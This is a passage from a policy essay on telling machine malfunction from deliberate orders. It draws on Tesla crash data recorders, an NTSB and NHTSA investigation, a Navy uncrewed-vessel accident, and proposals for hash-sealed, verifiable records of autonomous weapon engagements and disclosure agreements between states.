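The recorder is less useful for explaining why the software steered into the van. A UN working party concluded in 2022 that its main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control (reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules). The data could help to settle liability, but that was not the goal. The UN's rules for fully automated cars, adopted in June 2026, also require a data recorder (UN News, 2026). An amendment proposed while those rules were in draft would make cars keep camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs). With those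 images, investigators could begin to work out what the software had reacted to.

### When the log is accurate and misleading

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later Tesla's head of artificial intelligence wrote that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Tesla had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, confirmed it from the car's data within four weeks (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026).

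The driver had engaged the software, so what he told police was true but left out the important part. The data do not explain why he kept his foot down. He could have mistaken one pedal for the other, fallen ill or done it on purpose, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. The car's data quickly distinguished the driver's actions from the software's, but distinguishing a mistake from a deliberate act takes other evidence. B would face the same difficulty if A's records showed that an officer had approved the shot.

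A log can also be misleading about the machine's role. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. Its report *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. An investigator who checked only whether Autopilot was on at impact could therefore get the answer "no" even though Autopilot had been driving until just before the crash.

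The regulator rejected that answer and treated all 16 as Autopilot crashes. The figure does not show that Tesla designed the switch-off to avoid blame, since software that can no longer cope has to hand over control at some point. But it does mean that the period before the harm matters more than the instant it happened. Regulation 157 handles this fairly well. The timestamps it requires are too coarse to time a switch-off half a second before a crash, but entries with the same timestamp must show which came first, and investigators must be able to retrieve the entries from at least the last 30 seconds.

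An agreement between A and B should likewise require the two sides to report who or what controlled the boat during the minutes before the shot. Otherwise A could program its boats to pass control to a sailor on shore just as the gun fires, and then report truthfully that a person was in charge.

Drivers can also switch a system off without noticing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. The regulator studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the steering was cancelled. A log would correctly record that the driver switched off the steering, but the driver may have believed that the car was still steering.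 The regulator attributed these crashes to inattentive drivers combined with the design of the system.

In 131 of the 956 crashes, about 14 per cent, the regulator could not reach a conclusion. For the 510 most recent crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video and logs for some. Tesla did not know of every crash, because it received data only if the car had a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and mostly when the airbags or similar devices had gone off. Records from a boat that sinks, burns or loses its communications link will have similar gaps.

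### Evidence in the maker's hands

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. It took more than five years for the victims' side to obtain the data. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe what happened to it:

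1. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed that they had received it.
2. The car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.
3. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him some files and told him that they were corrupted.
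4. Tesla told the victims' lawyers for years that it did not have the snapshot. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database.
5. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker. Working from a copy of the contents, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with the confirmation from Tesla's servers.

Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything, in effect blaming a malfunction for its handling of the records. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to reimburse the victims for the cost of recovering the data.

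In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute about the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, filed a brief on 9 July and afterwards listed the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

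Both sides welcomed the snapshot when it finally appeared. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and had planned a path through them. At 62 miles per hour, it would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car had failed to warn him. The data established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide how much that mattered.

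The victims had a court that could order disclosure, and the police had kept the computers, but B would have neither advantage. The hacker believes Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today. A state that builds its own armed boats could restrict access to their data at least as tightly.

### A sealed record of each shot

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for a campaign group of scientists and other scholars that wanted a treaty requiring a human decision for each use of force. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, because someone could add one by throwing a software switch. They instead proposed checking each attack afterwards, using evidence that would stay with its owner but that the owner could not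 rewrite.

The method depends on a hash, a digital fingerprint. A hash program turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single bit produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a good hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash. A navy can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a secret file without giving away the secret. The scheme works in stages:

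1. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key with a personal code, and the weapon does not work without these keys.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. When the operator gives the command to fire, the part of this recording that runs up to and includes the command becomes the engagement record, and the state keeps it.
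4. A device on the console computes the record's hash and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because anyone may examine its design.
5. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box detects the shot by itself and notes when it happened.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes into an archive.
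7. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the record of that attack. The inspectors compute its hash again and compare it with the one in the archive.

Suppose A's boat fires in March, the inspectors copy the hash in April, and B challenges A in May. If A's navy has edited the video to make the patrol boat look more threatening, the hash of the edited file will not match the inspectors' copy. If the navy hands over the original, the hashes will match, and the inspectors will know that nobody has altered the record since the hash was made. Englert and colleagues also wanted a tamper-proof event log, but on the machine itself. An archive held by someone else also prevents the owner from denying that a record ever existed, which would have mattered in the Benavides case.

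The hash cannot recover a file that the owner has deleted or prove that the record was accurate when the box sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. They also assume that states will accept inspections that reveal little and do not cost too much. They describe the scheme as a sketch of initial thinking, and it has not been tested.

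The scheme was designed to show that a person approved an attack. To plead malfunction, A must show that nobody did, which is harder. The table lists what the glass boxes would show after the sinking, depending on the cause.

| What happened in A | Console's box | Boat's box | What B would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer ordered the sinking | A hash | A shot, then the same hash | Nothing about who fired |
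| An officer mistook the patrol boat for a smuggler | A hash | A shot, then the same hash | What the officer saw and believed |
| The boat fired because of a fault | Nothing | A shot without a hash | Whether the fault was real |
| The navy had switched off the approval step | Nothing | A shot without a hash | Who changed the setting, and when |
| C hijacked the boat | Nothing | A shot without a valid hash | Where the command came from |

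The bottom three rows look almost the same to B. The scheme would immediately show that A had broken the approval rule, but not whether it had done so on purpose. To distinguish a fault from a deliberate change, the boat's box would also have to record every settings change and new software version, as a car's recorder does.

A could also lodge a hash of the complete software before each voyage. After a sinking, engineers could load the version matching that hash into a test rig and replay the data from the boat's sensors. If the program fired again, that would support A's claim of a malfunction. But an order written into the code beforehand would also make it fire again, so the engineers would need to test it on other vessels too. A program that mistakes wave patterns for warships should sometimes fire at fishing boats and A's own vessels, so firing only at B's patrols would suggest an order.

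The archive would reveal slightly more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann say a thief would get, because the times stored with the hashes would show when and how often a state had used its weapons. A and B could avoid this by sealing everything the recorder holds once an hour, whether or not a boat has fired. A could then send the hashes directly to B, without a treaty organisation. If a boat fired at 02.14 and A sent the next hash at 03.00, A would have 46 minutes to forge the record, but sending a hash every minute would leave almost no time.

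In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that such records, combined with inspections and intelligence, should make cheating not worth the risk. The formal models give this some support. Under a fault-based penalty of 100, B deters gains of up to 20 if it can prove one order in five. If sealed records let it prove four orders in five, it would deter gains of up to 80, and an honest A would still lose nothing. But this requires A to use only weapons with glass boxes. A could also cheat by fitting out a boat without one, and the best evidence of that would come from intelligence or inspections.

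### A command that nobody meant to give

On 23 June 2025 a small support boat was towing one of the US Navy's uncrewed vessels during a test at Channel Islands Harbor in California. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), the vessel suddenly sped up in response to a command that nobody had meant to send. The support boat overturned, and its captain ended up in the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The reported causes were software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the vessel's own systems and separate autonomy software.

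The Navy owned the vessel, was running the test and had no reason to suspect an attack, all advantages that B would lack. Even so, the cause could not be attributed neatly to either a person or a machine. A log that stored only the commands the vessel received would have contained an order to accelerate, which an outsider could have taken as proof that somebody had meant to ram the boat.

A's engagement records would therefore need to show each command, where it came from and what was on the sender's screen. The recording of the operator's hands in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would help if someone had pressed the wrong key. If two programs had misinterpreted each other's messages, investigators would need those messages and probably help from the companies that wrote the programs. A recorder can help answer such questions only if its designers anticipated them, and it cannot record what a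 person intended.

### Why silence can count against an owner

If an innocent owner can easily prove its innocence, B can learn something from a refusal to open the records. Economists call this reasoning unravelling. Suppose many states own armed boats, and each blames a sinking on a malfunction. The state with the clearest evidence of a fault opens its records first. The remaining states now look slightly more suspicious as a group, so the one with the next clearest evidence does better by opening its own. This continues until the only states that still refuse are those whose records contain an order.

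B can identify a guilty A without seeing its records if every innocent owner would open its own. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A ordered a sinking, and will strike back if it puts the chance above 75 per cent. A's refusal to open its records would raise the chance to 100 per cent. An innocent A would open them, because the embarrassment and lost secrets might do it 5 units of harm, while B's punishment would do it 100.

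Now let s be the share of innocent owners who would refuse or be unable to show anything. With an order and a malfunction equally likely beforehand, the chance of an order after a refusal is

1 / (1 + s).

If one innocent owner in ten would refuse to hand over its records, a refusal puts the chance of an order at 91 per cent, and B strikes back. If half would refuse, the chance is 67 per cent, and B does not. B strikes back only if fewer than one in three would refuse. If innocent navies lacked records as often as the American regulator failed to reach a conclusion about a Tesla crash, about 14 per cent of the time, a refusal would still put the chance of an order at 88 per cent. Lost data alone would therefore not stop B from striking back, but several other reasons for refusing might.

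Secrecy is the most serious problem. Records from an armed boat would show what its sensors can detect, how its software recognises targets and which messages its navy sends. Most navies might refuse to show a rival such data even if they were innocent, as the American government might have done if it had boarded the Chinese ship. A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of guilt.

An owner innocent of ordering the harm may also withhold records because they would reveal other wrongdoing. India's missile was not an attack, but a full record would have shown that officers were at fault. The Pentagon has held back its inquiry into the Minab strike, although its personnel apparently thought they were attacking a military site. An innocent owner may also have nothing to gain from cooperating, as when Ukraine gave Polish prosecutors no help over the missile that fell in Przewodów.

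Secrecy is the easiest of these to reduce. A could show its records to a neutral inspector who tells B only whether the hashes match, whether anyone gave a command and whether the approval step was on. Gubrud and Altmann similarly proposed that a state could reveal selected details to the treaty organisation. B could also agree not to use the records to claim damages for poor maintenance, which would give an innocent but embarrassed A less reason to hide them.

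Disclosure also fails if the victim does not trust what it sees. Let f be the chance that a guilty A could produce a convincing false record. If all innocent owners open their records, the chance of an order after B has seen a record that clears A is

f / (1 + f).

If B's fleet is so exposed that B strikes back when it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that A gave the order, A's record will satisfy B only if f, the chance that a guilty A could forge it, is less than a third. If f were a half, B would still see a 33 per cent chance of guilt and would attack an honest A that had opened its records. Hashes lodged in advance help mainly by lowering f. They help less if B's ministers don't believe that hashes work, or if B's public trusts nothing from A.

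In Baliga and colleagues' model, seeing only some of the records can lead to more attacks, so B should be wary of an agreement that lets it see only the records A chooses to keep.

### Procedures agreed in advance

An owner is more likely to open its records if it promised to do so before anything went wrong. Navies have made comparable promises. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. The agreement forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, but it does not limit either side's weapons. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and meet regularly to review how the agreement is working.

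For A and B, the regular meeting might be the most useful part. A single claim of malfunction is hard to judge, but after three sinkings in three seasons, B could raise all three and ask A's admirals what they had repaired after each. The admirals would have to answer to the same officers the following year.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states adopt a similar agreement for autonomous systems, partly to reduce doubt about whether people had intended what a machine did. The rules would have to be more explicit than those of 1972, because a captain can interpret an instruction not to simulate attacks, but an autonomous armed boat needs a programmed list of the movements that count as simulated attacks. The underwater vehicles that answered sonar with jamming, and jamming with warning shots, would not have fought if both navies had programmed them to treat sonar as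 harmless. The list would also help after an incident, because a boat that broke the rules must have malfunctioned, run the wrong software or followed an order.

A hotline lets A speak before B has decided what to do. A call alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, since A would also call if it had ordered the shot. A hash of the boat's records, sent to B within minutes of the shot, would be harder to fake. A could send it before its own lawyers had read the records and without deciding whether to disclose them. If A had ordered the shot, it would have to either commit itself to a record that contained the order or forge a different one within minutes.

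Governments have done parts of this case by case. Belarus said it had warned its neighbours about stray drones in 2025, and Ukraine offered Lithuania information about one in 2026, but neither gave the other side a right to see the evidence. Governments are working in Geneva on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, which could include such a right.

A joint inquiry would let both sides' experts examine the same data. The National Transportation Safety Board does something similar with car crashes. Tesla and the county sheriff are both parties to its Katy investigation, so Tesla's engineers can explain the data, but the board determines the probable cause. For A and B, an investigator from a third country would lead the inquiry, with A's engineers and B's officers as parties. They could begin by testing the sister boats for the same fault.

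The agreement would also need to cover A's refusal to cooperate. A and B could set a deadline, say 14 days, after which they would treat missing records as proof of an order and A would owe the full penalty. A would then gain nothing by losing records on purpose, but it would also be punished if it was honest and its recorder sank with the boat. The two navies could reduce that problem by having the boats transmit records to shore while they sail, with a third country holding encrypted copies. They could also limit the penalty to money, which B could refund if A turned out to be innocent.
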